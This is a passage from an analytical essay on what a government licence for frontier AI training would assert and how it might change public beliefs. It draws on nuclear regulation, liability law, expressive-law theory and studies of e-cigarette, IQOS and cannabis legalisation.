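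The more freedom a statute gives an official, the more of the official's judgement a licence reflects. In *Norms of Higher Order*, von Wright describes the rules by which one authority lets another make rules. The lower authority may choose whether to use this power, unless the higher authority also orders it to. Many American states, for example, require officials to issue a permit to carry a gun to everyone who meets a list of conditions. An official who issues one confirms that the applicant meets the conditions, but does not decide whether that person should carry a gun. Under such a scheme, the legislature makes any judgement about the activity.

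That judgement may be a moral one. Van der Burg (2001) argues in *The Expressive and Communicative Functions of Law* that legislation on moral questions is rarely neutral, so a country's law on euthanasia expresses how its people regard human life. This supports the view that a licensing statute would express something about training, though not necessarily approval. Van der Burg observes that the Dutch approach many questions about drugs through their image of themselves as a tolerant society. A law made on that basis expresses an opinion about tolerance more than about drugs. He adds that legislators often have to act before they have made up their minds, so we should treat some laws as provisional. A legislature could likewise license frontier training before deciding whether it approves.

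### Tolerable and acceptable risk

British nuclear regulators have tried harder than most to explain what a licence for a dangerous activity means. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain?*, Britain began licensing civil nuclear power stations under a 1959 law, after a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale released radioactive material. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed power station at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992.

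The document states, "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." People find a risk acceptable when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and are confident that someone is controlling it properly. They still expect to keep it under review and reduce it further if they can.

HSE turned this into three bands:

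- **Unacceptable.** The risk is so great, or the outcome so bad, that the regulator must refuse the activity altogether.
- **Tolerable.** The activity may go ahead, but only if the operator has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary.

HSE's guideline for the top of the tolerable band is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who usually have less choice about the risk. The bottom of the band is about 1 in a million for both groups. For comparison, HSE puts the yearly chance of being killed by lightning at 1 in 10 million.

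In the middle band, the operator must do more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require. The key case, as HSE notes, is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a precaution would prevent one death every 20 years, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The precaution is then worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £150,000 a year, the operator could reject it on an ordinary comparison, but would probably have to pay for it under the British test, because £150,000 is not grossly more than £100,000.

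A state that calls a risk tolerable takes on the continuing work of assessing and controlling it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites where a major accident could happen, says that people tolerate risks in the middle band because they expect them to be properly assessed and the results used to choose controls. If a government granted licences on this basis and then dismissed its inspectors, it could no longer justifiably call the risk tolerable.

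HSE also separated safety from the question of whether Britain should have nuclear power. It rejected the idea that an activity may go ahead simply because there are ways to control its dangers, particularly where estimates of the risk are very uncertain. It based licensing decisions only on its view of a plant's safety and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, so any approval of nuclear power came from Parliament rather than the inspectors.

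The word "tolerable" is more of a problem in safety regulation than it was for the Edict of Nantes. The French crown put up with something that offended the crown itself, while a safety regulator puts up with a danger to other people, some of whom may get none of the benefit. HSE recognised this, and wrote that final judgements about whether a risk is tolerable belong to the people who have to bear it, and not to experts alone. In practice those people decide through elections and public inquiries, so others can accept a risk on behalf of a minority that opposed it.

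The British bands could forbid a great deal of frontier training. The higher guesses in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* put the yearly chance of extinction above 1 per cent, over a hundred times HSE's limit for members of the public. A regulator who believed those guesses would have to refuse a licence, whatever the benefits. Granting one would therefore mean rejecting those guesses and taking a position on a question that experts have not settled. The "tolerable" standard lets the regulator avoid claiming that training is safe, but still requires a claim that the risk is below the limit.

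### When the law requires a finding of safety

American nuclear law requires a more positive statement. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an applicant must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enough information to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define adequate protection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that it need not mean zero risk, but that the Commission may not consider cost when deciding what it requires. The Commission may consider cost only when it demands measures beyond adequate protection.

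In the British scheme, cost matters throughout the middle band, and the operator still has a duty to reduce the risk. The American finding is closer to a threshold. When the Commission makes it, it states that the public has enough protection, and any further improvement usually needs its own justification. Although "adequate" is modest praise, a licence based on this finding clearly signals that the activity is "acceptable" in the second sense, that officials have judged it safe enough.

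In 1956 the Commission's predecessor postponed the judgement by letting a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before anyone had established that it could run safely. Trade unions sued, but in *Power Reactor Development Co. v International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961) the Supreme Court sided with the government, ruling that the definitive safety finding could wait until the company applied to operate the reactor. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. The company got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, although nobody outside the plant was harmed.

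Proposals to license the training and release of a model separately follow the same pattern. But unlike a reactor without fuel, which cannot melt down, an unreleased model can do harm, so the public could be exposed to the danger for months before the regulator makes its finding.

### Does permission excuse the harm?

If permission meant approval, we might expect a permit to protect its holder from lawsuits by people the activity injures. Courts have considered many times whether permits do this, and their answers depend on the statute.

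In 2006 Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields bought a bungalow in Suffolk, near a stadium and a track used for motor sports. The local authority had given planning permission for the racing. The couple sued over the noise, and in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014) the UK Supreme Court held that planning permission is normally no defence to a claim of nuisance, the legal wrong of unreasonably disturbing a neighbour's use of their land. Lord Neuberger thought it wrong in principle that a planning authority could take away a neighbour's right to object without compensation. The permission could still matter, since its noise limits might help a court judge what was reasonable. The public interest might also persuade a court to award money instead of stopping the racing.

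In English law, an Act of Parliament can take away neighbours' right to sue over a nuisance, but planning permission normally cannot. If an Act authorises a project, such as an oil refinery, neighbours generally cannot sue over a nuisance that the project was bound to cause.

The US Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient's artery during surgery, and the Court held that he could not sue under state law over the design or label that the FDA had approved. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug went wrong, and the Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded for an inadequate warning.

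The Court decided the catheter and drug cases differently because different laws applied, not because the FDA had approved one product more strongly than the other. The law on medical devices bars states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement. The law on prescription drugs had no equivalent clause, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court rejected the manufacturer's argument that the FDA's approval of the label should have settled the matter.

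How thoroughly the FDA examined a device also mattered. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a claim over a pacemaker that the FDA let onto the market as substantially equivalent to an older one, without properly examining whether either was safe. In *Riegel* the Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review of a new device, but only about 20 on a review for equivalence. The full review produced specific federal requirements that a jury's verdict could conflict with.

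Licensed developers of AI models would probably ask for liability protection like Medtronic's, which would change what their licences meant. Without it, the state would permit the training but the developer would remain liable for harm. With it, people harmed by a model could no longer argue to a jury that the developer should have done more than the regulator required. In von Wright's terms, the developer's permission would have moved from toleration towards a right.

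### What each kind of training licence would assert

A government could use any of these legal forms in a statute on frontier training, and an official granting a licence would be asserting something different under each.

| Form of licence | What the authority asserts when it grants one |
|---|---|
| Fixed conditions, with no discretion to refuse | The developer has met the listed conditions, such as passing a security audit |
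| Tolerable risk | The danger is below an upper limit, and the developer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution |
| Finding of adequate protection | The public has enough protection from this training run |
| Permission to train, with the safety finding deferred until release | The developer's plans are good enough to begin, but nobody has yet judged the finished model |
| Any of these, with protection from lawsuits | The same, and injured people may not ask a jury to demand more |

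None of these forms requires the authority to say that frontier training is morally right. The legislature comes closer to saying so, because it decides that the possible benefits justify letting some training go ahead. But it could make that decision reluctantly.

With the tests now available before a training run begins, a regulator would struggle to support a finding of adequate protection and would have little basis for placing the risk in HSE's bands. It could truthfully confirm that a developer had met fixed conditions. Such a licence would assert the least about safety, but it might also protect people the least, since the official would have to issue it even if something outside those conditions looked alarming. A regulator with the power to refuse on any safety ground could offer better protection, but granting a licence would then come closer to judging the training safe enough.

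## How could a licence change what people believe?

Even if a regulator words a licence to certify only that a developer passed a security audit, people may conclude that the training is safe, or that most of their neighbours are happy with it. Legal scholars call the study of such effects expressive law. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) distinguished the law's function of "making statements" from its direct control of behaviour. He thought governments could use such statements to change social norms, which are shared expectations about how people should behave. He also argued that a legislature should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. By that test, a licence should be judged mainly by what people do once they hear of it, rather than by whether it sounds like an endorsement.

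In a 2015 book, the legal scholar Richard McAdams explained how a law could change behaviour without the threat of punishment, because people can learn from it or use it to coordinate. In *Expressive law and social norms*, a 2024 survey of the research, Nadler adds that a law can change what an act means to people. A training licence could have all these effects at once, and they might push opinion in different directions.

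### What people learn about the risk

Officials often know more about a danger than the public does, so people can learn about it from the rules officials make. If a new law requires seatbelts, people can infer that legislators think driving without one is risky. Nadler also gives the example of a mountain road, where a double yellow line shows drivers that officials consider overtaking too dangerous there, and a dashed line marks where they allow it.

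A licensing law could make people more worried about frontier training in general, while each licence made them less worried about the company that received it. The road markings can have a similar effect. A driver new to the road learns from the first double line that the road is dangerous, and may then take each dashed stretch as an assurance that overtaking is safe there.

How much a licence should reassure people depends on what the regulator tested. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, asked whether safety regulation changes what consumers believe about products, in addition to making them safer. In their model of approval regulation, the experiments are unbiased and nobody can predict the results. Consumers therefore have good reason to trust a product that passed, even if they never read the results. They have less reason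 to trust a licensed training run, because there is no model to test yet. But people who have learned to trust approved medicines might trust a licensed model in the same way. Experimenters have studied this habit with other authorised products.

### The same licence can alarm or reassure

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how one licence could have opposite effects. Suppose the risk of frontier training is low, medium or high, and a member of the public thinks each equally likely. The regulator knows more, though not everything, and can make no rule, require a licence or ban the training. The table shows how likely it is to make each choice. The numbers are invented for illustration.

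| | No rule | Licence | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this choice if the risk is low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of this choice if the risk is medium | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chance of this choice if the risk is high | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of high risk, after people see the choice** | **0.09** | **0.31** | **0.83** |

Each figure in the bottom row is the chance of that choice when the risk is high, divided by the sum of its chances at all three risk levels. This works because the three levels started out equally likely. For a licence, that is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.31.

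People who see a licence should therefore be much more worried than if the regulator had decided not to regulate, and much less worried than if it had banned the training. Someone who says licensing marks AI as dangerous and someone who says it makes AI look safe may agree on every number in the table, but the first is comparing the licence with no regulation and the second is comparing it with a ban.

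The change from what people believed beforehand is less clear. The probability of high risk barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.31, but low risk falls from 0.33 to 0.15, and medium risk becomes the most likely, at 0.54. Whether people should worry more depends on how bad they think the worst case is. If low-risk training does no harm, the licence should raise their estimate of the expected harm, unless they think high-risk training is more than eight times as harmful as medium-risk training, in which case it should lower it. Someone who thinks of high risk as human extinction should therefore find the licence slightly reassuring, while someone who thinks of it as a bad industrial accident might find it slightly alarming.

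The effect also depends on which choices were politically possible, and a licence reassures people more when a ban was one of them. If everyone knows that the legislature would never accept a ban, so the regulator issues a licence whenever it would otherwise have banned the training, the probability of high risk after a licence is 0.47. If instead the public has demanded action, and the regulator issues a licence whenever it would otherwise have made no rule, the probability is 0.21.

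Now suppose that the regulator issues licences 40 per cent of the time whatever the risk, perhaps because it copies other countries. The probability of high risk after a licence is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4), or one third, which is what people believed already. A licence gives no information about the risk if the regulator licenses equally often at every level of risk. But people who *think* that the regulator weighed the danger will still change their minds, and better arithmetic would not correct this because their mistake is about how the regulator decides.

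### What people learn about each other

People can also learn from a law what others think. Elected legislators have reason to know their voters' opinions, and citizens often misjudge one another's opinions. Nadler gives the example of white people in the mid-twentieth-century American South who had begun to doubt segregation but kept quiet because they thought everyone around them supported it. A new law can correct this kind of mistake if people believe it reflects a broad consensus. It can also change the minds of people who want to agree with their group.

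A licensing law might show people who privately worry about AI that their worry is common, which would help campaigners for stricter rules. But people who want a halt might conclude from the same law that most voters have settled for something milder. A vote for licensing doesn't show whether the voter would have preferred a ban, so the law could make opposition to frontier training look weaker than it is.

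### What people expect others to do

At a junction with a give-way sign, drivers on the minor road stop partly because they expect drivers on the major road to keep going. Nobody has to think it morally right for the major road to have priority. Nadler explains that a law can help people coordinate in this way even when they want different things. If two people claim the same land but would each rather lose it than fight, they can avoid a fight by following the law.

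AI developers have a similar problem if each would take costly precautions as long as its rivals did too. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one of its executives cited competitors' behaviour as the reason. A licence with the same conditions for every developer could help, because each company would expect the others to meet them. This would work even if the licence didn't change anyone's opinion of frontier training.

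A licence could make frontier AI training more normal without persuading anyone that it was safe. If investors and suppliers expected licensed training to continue for decades, they might build power stations and chip factories for it, and engineers might plan their careers around it, even if all of them considered it dangerous.

Coordination through law depends on people expecting others to obey. Mitu Gulati, who reviewed research on the expressive effects of law, observed on a visit to his hometown in India that most drivers there treated a stop sign as a suggestion. A driver who came to a full stop would probably have caused an accident. Similarly, a developer that obeyed a licensing law while its rivals ignored it would lose business.

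### What the act comes to mean

Regulating an activity does not always make it respectable. In the 1950s, Americans could smoke in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes. Over the following decades, authorities taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and limited where people could smoke. Smoking remained legal, but many Americans came to see it as dangerous and disgusting.

It is hard to say how much of the change the law caused. Nadler thinks that the rules, the medical evidence and public disapproval strengthened one another, and that evidence of harm to non-smokers turned smoking into a moral issue. The rules also made the disapproval visible, since anyone could see smokers huddled outside office buildings. The conditions of a training licence would mostly apply inside data centres, where the public would not see them.

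A licence could also change the meaning of training by giving people something worse to compare it with. Sunstein (2021), in *What Is Normal*, argued that whether conduct seems unethical depends on what other conduct people see. When behaviour in general gets worse, an act that used to look bad may come to look fine. A licensing law would create a new offence, unlicensed training, and a licensed developer might look responsible beside companies that committed it, even if its own work had not changed. Sunstein's argument also implies that if licence conditions made the whole industry more careful, practices that are ordinary today might come to look reckless.

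A developer's employees may change their beliefs because of what they do. In a classic experiment that Nadler describes, people who had to choose between two products they liked about equally came to like the chosen one more and the other one less. Such changes are more likely when people feel they chose freely. No one is forced to apply for a training licence, so engineers who had spent months arguing that their training run was safe might well become more convinced that it was.

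### When a penalty became a price

The closest example of the change in meaning that people fear from licences comes from a study of parents who collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it.

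For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a month's day care cost 1,400. The other four centres introduced no fine. After 12 weeks, the six centres abolished the fine without explanation.

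| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after they removed it. It changed little in the centres without a fine.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine replaced a moral duty with a purchase. Parents had thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, but now saw her extra time as a service they could buy. To explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, the researchers had to assume a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They had seen something similar in an experiment where they paid people a flat fee to answer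 50 questions from an intelligence test. People who were also promised a tiny sum for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents knew about the penalty for lateness, not their moral view of it. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child. Gneezy and Rustichini described this as a game in which some owners are severe enough to expel a child, while others can only charge a fine. Parents can't tell which kind they are dealing with, so they limit their lateness. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is the mild kind. Parents then know the worst that can happen, even after she withdraws the fine. The researchers could not reject either explanation with their data.

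Later evidence suggests that the effect is not general. *Is a Fine Still a Price* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people about the situation. Fines deterred respondents and displaced very little of their social motivation, and respondents returned to their earlier behaviour once the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but a French city that fined late parents also found the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The city had justified its fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, charged more for longer delays, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

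A licence is less like a price than the Haifa fine was, because a licensing authority can turn an applicant away, whereas anyone who pays a price can have the service without giving a reason. But a licence becomes more like a price as officials lose the power to refuse. If they had to license every developer that passed a fixed security audit, any company that could afford the audit could train a model. Its managers might stop asking whether they should train one and ask only whether they qualified.

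A licence can displace a developer's sense of duty only if the developer has one. Developers may have less voluntary caution to lose than the parents at the Haifa day-care centres had. Those parents saw the teacher they kept waiting, while the people whom a training run endangers are mostly strangers to the developer. Competition had also weakened Anthropic's restraint without any licensing law.

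The second explanation for the lateness is more worrying here. AI companies do not know how governments would respond to a reckless training run, and fear of a ban or criminal prosecution may make them more careful. A licensing law with small penalties would show them that the government is lenient, and they might remember this even if a later legislature repealed the law. If officials actually refused and revoked licences, companies would instead learn that the government is strict.

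### When laws fail to change minds

A licensing law can't signal anything to people who have never heard of it. Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, argues that a law's expressive effects depend on people knowing more about the law than about how those around them behave, which is rare. In a 2008 German study, fewer than half of people knew of a comprehensive policy on workplace harassment passed two years earlier. Roy also cites research showing that people often guess what the law says from what they see others do. For example, British employees who said they knew the law on sexual harassment filled in the details from their own workplaces. People who see AI companies openly building larger models may likewise assume that officials already check them, so a real licence would change their beliefs very little. Investors, who can pay lawyers to read the statute, would probably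 react more.

Roy's other condition is that people think the state represents those whose opinions matter to them. An engineer may care more about colleagues' opinions of a training run than about Congress's. According to Roy, a law is most likely to change attitudes where no clear custom exists, the rule is unambiguous and people expect others to obey. French people relied on the law to judge how to behave in the first Covid lockdown, but resisted more in the second, when they had formed their own habits and expectations. Most of the public has no customs about training AI models, so a licence might influence them more if it came early. AI laboratories have such customs, so a licence might have less influence there.

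Distrust can cancel or reverse the effect. Nadler reports that many supporters of Donald Trump believed the federal government was corrupt, and that some protested against mask and vaccine mandates. In the Bayesian example, someone who thinks AI companies control the regulator would expect it to issue licences whatever the risk, so they would learn nothing from a licence. Someone who thinks the regulator licenses training mainly when the companies have something to hide would become more worried.

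People with strong moral convictions are hard to sway, and may react angrily to a law that offends them. In one experiment, researchers told supporters of abortion rights about a legal outcome that either matched their view or went against it. Those told of the unwelcome outcome were more likely to steal a borrowed pen. Licensing a training run would probably not reassure committed opponents of superintelligence, and might make them campaign harder. Any reassurance would mostly affect people without firm views, but those are the people a campaign for a ban needs to win over.

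People may defend an activity more strongly when a law seems to attack their group. American gun sales have risen after mass shootings, and Nadler cites data suggesting that buyers feared new restrictions more than violence. AI developers might similarly hurry to begin large training runs before a licensing law took effect. They could do this just to avoid the cost of applying, so a rush would not prove that the law had offended them. But programmers who see freely shared software as part of their identity might feel attacked and come to regard unlicensed training as a matter of principle.

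Many people in the United States opposed taxes on sugary drinks because they resented the government trying to influence a personal choice, even when they wanted to be healthier. This objection applies less to frontier AI training because its risks fall on other people. Americans similarly accepted rules on smoking more readily once they learned that it harmed bystanders.

Roy warns that a law can do damage even if it fails to change minds. When people see others openly break a law, they learn that the state does not enforce it and that their neighbours don't mind. A licensing law with too few inspectors could therefore make developers less inclined to obey later laws.

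## What happened to beliefs when other risks were licensed or legalised?

Researchers have had no AI training licences to study, so the nearest evidence comes from things governments have licensed or legalised, such as e-cigarettes, cannabis, ivory and speculative investments.

The most reliable way to find out whether a permit changes beliefs is a randomised experiment. Researchers show some people a message about the permit and show others the same material without it, so any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. But people who see one advertisement in an online survey may forget it within hours. Comparing places before and after a legal change can show how beliefs shift over years, but the law's own effect is hard to isolate because legalisation also brings shops, advertising and lower prices, and voters tend to legalise things they have already stopped worrying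 about. The cheapest method is to ask people what they would do if a product were regulated, though they may not act as they predict.

### E-cigarettes authorised by the FDA

Companies sold e-cigarettes in the United States for years without needing permission, as they have with frontier AI. E-cigarette companies now need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put a product on the market or keep it there. The agency weighs the smokers who might switch to the product against the people who don't use tobacco and might start. *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults* (La Capria, Hamilton-Moseley and colleagues, 2024) stresses that authorisation makes a product legal to sell and does not mean that the FDA considers it safe. It reports that the FDA had authorised just over 20 products since 2021 and had refused more than a million.

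*The impact of exposure to FDA e-cigarette authorization messages on product perceptions* (Wackowski, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2022 experiment on how people interpret such an authorisation. The researchers showed 866 adults who smoked and 859 young people aged 15 to 20 an advertisement for an invented brand of e-cigarette. The control group's advertisement did not mention the FDA. Three other groups saw advertisements with the words "authorized for sale by FDA" in plain text, with the agency's logo, or as a stamp of approval (US law does not let tobacco companies claim FDA approval). The last group read an invented news story about the authorisation and then saw the control advertisement.

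None of the messages made the adult smokers more interested in the product or open to trying it, but the news story lowered their ratings of how harmful it was compared with cigarettes (a regression coefficient of −0.25, p = 0.04). This is weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 25 comparisons, and the researchers compared four messages with the control on several outcomes. The smokers may also have been right to lower their ratings, since e-cigarettes expose people to fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do.

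Among the young people who had already tried e-cigarettes, those who saw the FDA logo had 6.3 times the odds of being open to using the product, compared with similar people in the control group. If half of the control group had been open to it, that would mean about 86 per cent of those who saw the logo were. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.67 to 23.9 (about 63 to 96 per cent on the same assumption), because the comparison involved only part of two groups of about 170 people. The logo probably had some effect, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

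Wackowski and colleagues also asked participants directly about the authorisation claim. About 40 per cent agreed that it made them think the product was safe to use, which is the mistake critics of AI licensing would predict. Only 14 to 19 per cent agreed that it made them more interested in trying the product. Even that may be an overestimate, because the adults who saw the claim were no more interested than those who didn't.

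In 2023, La Capria and colleagues interviewed 25 people aged 18 to 29 about FDA authorisation of e-cigarettes. None used tobacco, but none had firmly ruled out e-cigarettes. Many took authorisation to mean that the FDA had tested the ingredients and checked the quality, and that authorised products were less harmful than others. Some were puzzled that the agency would authorise something they thought harmful. One woman said she didn't know what authorisation involved, but guessed that authorised products were "the safest option to use".

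Almost all of them still had no interest in using the products. Most didn't want to vape at all, and they thought the authorised e-cigarettes, which came only in tobacco or original flavours, were dull and meant for older smokers. A man of 24 said they looked "like computer parts". So the FDA's authorisation reassured these young people, but its choice of products discouraged them. The study can't show how common either reaction is, because it interviewed only 25 volunteers from one part of Maryland. But it shows that the conditions of a licence can also influence how people see a product, if they can see the results of those conditions. That influence may have changed since May 2026, when the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026) described the products as authorised but "not approved", a distinction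 that many of La Capria's interviewees had missed.

People can also react badly to an authorisation. *Public perceptions of the FDA's marketing authorization of Vuse on Twitter/X* examined posts about the FDA's decision to authorise Vuse, an e-cigarette brand. La Capria and colleagues describe the reaction it found as more negative than positive, because people were wary of the health risks. People who post about a regulator's decision probably have stronger opinions than most, so they may be harder to reassure.

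A later survey of smokers' intentions cannot show whether FDA authorisation made e-cigarettes more appealing, because it did not ask a similar group about unauthorised ones. For *Intentions to Use FDA-authorized E-cigarettes among Adults Who Smoke Cigarettes*, Chen-Sankey, La Capria and colleagues (2026) had 2,612 smokers read a description of authorised e-cigarettes in 2024, and 53 per cent said they were at least somewhat interested in using them. Smokers who planned to quit, or who had vaped before, were more interested than others, which suggests that many of them had reasons other than FDA authorisation.

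### A heated tobacco product with an official endorsement

IQOS, made by Philip Morris International, heats tobacco without burning it. It was the first heated tobacco product that the FDA allowed a company to advertise as reducing exposure to harmful chemicals. The agency did not allow the stronger claim that IQOS reduced the risk of disease.

Berg, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of FDA endorsement and modified risk versus exposure messaging*, tested both claims on 1,128 American and 1,094 Israeli adults in late 2021. Each advertisement carried the reduced-exposure claim, a reduced-risk claim or neither, along with one of two messages about the FDA or no FDA message, for nine combinations in all. Each person saw two advertisements.

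One of the FDA messages said that the agency had examined IQOS and "concluded that IQOS is a better choice for adult smokers". People who saw it were more likely to say they would suggest IQOS to smokers, with odds 1.19 times those of people who saw no FDA message (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.37). If half of the people who saw no FDA message gave a certain rating or higher, about 54 per cent of those who saw this one would do so. That is a small effect for a message that came close to a recommendation, and it is the only effect of either FDA message in Berg and colleagues' summary of their results.

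The claim about exposure had a broader effect. People who did not see it had 1.29 times the odds of giving IQOS a higher rating for harm relative to cigarettes, and 1.23 times the odds of giving it a higher rating for disease risk, even though the claim was only about exposure. The FDA messages did not change the effects of the exposure and risk claims. Men, cigarette users and Israelis thought IQOS was less harmful than other participants did, and were more willing to try or suggest it, regardless of which messages they saw.

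In 2022 the same research group interviewed 84 American and Israeli adults about these messages (Berg, Levine and colleagues, 2024, *Qualitative examination of US and Israeli adults' perceptions of IQOS advertising messages*). Half found a claim more credible if it referred to scientific studies or the FDA, while half were sceptical because the advertisements gave no details of the research. Most saw no difference between reducing exposure and reducing risk, and most paraphrased the messages as "safer", "healthier" or "less harmful".

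The FDA allowed one claim and refused the other, but most people who read both could not tell them apart. If a regulator calls a training run "tolerable", people may likewise take it to mean "acceptable".

### Court rulings and legal thresholds

People may treat a law as evidence of what others think more than as evidence about the risk. Tankard and Paluck (2017) tested this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, shortly before the US Supreme Court decided whether same-sex couples had a right to marry. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, they gave more than 1,600 people one of two versions of an article about the case. The version that presented a favourable ruling as likely made readers more supportive of same-sex marriage and more likely to think that other Americans supported it.

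Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times around the real ruling in June 2015. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that this was true of both liberals and conservatives, and suggests that people may have seen the Court as a good judge of where public opinion was heading. If a licensing law worked similarly, people who feared frontier training would still fear it but would think fewer others shared their fear.

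A ruling can also have the opposite effect on what people think others believe. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the ruling. Between the second and third surveys, the share who said that people in America believed abortion should be legal rose by 2.4 percentage points among people surveyed repeatedly, and by 2.0 points in separate samples. Clark and colleagues think this happened because the news was full of opposition to the ruling. If the same happened with AI, people would learn from protests against a licence that training was unpopular, but only if the protests made the news.

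They also found that the ruling changed beliefs about a matter of fact. The case concerned a state law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Respondents' average estimate of when a fetus could survive outside the womb was above 15 weeks before the ruling and below it afterwards. Doctors usually put it at well over 20 weeks. People seem to have treated a number from the law as medical information. Similarly, if a law required a licence for training above 10²⁶ operations, people might conclude that training below that figure is safe.

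Laws and norms usually change together, so it is hard to know which moved the other. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, separated the effect of a law from its causes by using the sharp thresholds that many laws set where nothing else changes sharply. For example, selling beer to someone just under the legal age is almost the same act as selling it to someone just over it. If people think the first sale is much worse, the law is the likely reason.

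Lane and colleagues ran experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Participants read about acts on either side of a legal limit and earned money for correctly judging how appropriate *other* people would find them. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers reported that these judgements differed sharply at the legal limits for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and carrying undeclared cash into a country. The differences were weak or absent for drink driving and speeding. Judgements did not jump at made-up thresholds that had no legal meaning. In a later experiment with about 4,000 people, Goerges, Lane and colleagues confirmed that laws influence norms and found little sign that the effect varied with gender or race.

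According to Lane and colleagues, the jump occurs because someone who breaks a law accepts the risk of a penalty and a criminal record, so others infer that they care less about harming people. This could happen even if people learned nothing from the law about how dangerous the act is. Lane and colleagues suspect that the effect was weak for speeding because people can speed without meaning to and often get away with it. Nobody could start a frontier training run by accident, so on this account a licensing law should strongly stigmatise unlicensed training if officials could detect it.

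The experiments measure only the gap between how people judge the legal act and the illegal one, so they do not show whether the law makes the illegal act look worse or the legal one look better. Only an improvement in how people see the legal act would support the legitimation argument.

How people react may also depend on who changes the law. A study published in *PNAS* compared American states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves with those where the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling imposed it. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, anti-gay bias fell more sharply in the states that legalised it themselves. Inverse reports that in the 15 other states, bias had been falling before the ruling and rose after it. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told Inverse that their data could not explain the backlash. He suspected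 that people had felt their values were threatened, and that the rise had since levelled off. The two groups of states also differed in politics and religion, so who made the decision may not fully explain the contrast.

### Legalising cannabis

Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational cannabis for adults in November 2012. *Association of State Recreational Marijuana Laws With Adolescent Marijuana Use* (Cerdá and colleagues, 2017) used a national survey of about 250,000 pupils to test whether teenagers saw the drug as less harmful after legalisation. It compared the change in teenagers' views in each state with the change over the same years in states that had not legalised recreational cannabis.

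| Change from 2010–12 to 2013–15, in percentage points | Washington | States that had not legalised |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils aged about 13–14 who thought cannabis harmful | −14.2 | −4.9 |
| Pupils aged about 15–16 who thought cannabis harmful | −16.1 | −7.2 |
| Pupils aged about 13–14 who used cannabis | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Pupils aged about 15–16 who used cannabis | +4.1 | −0.9 |

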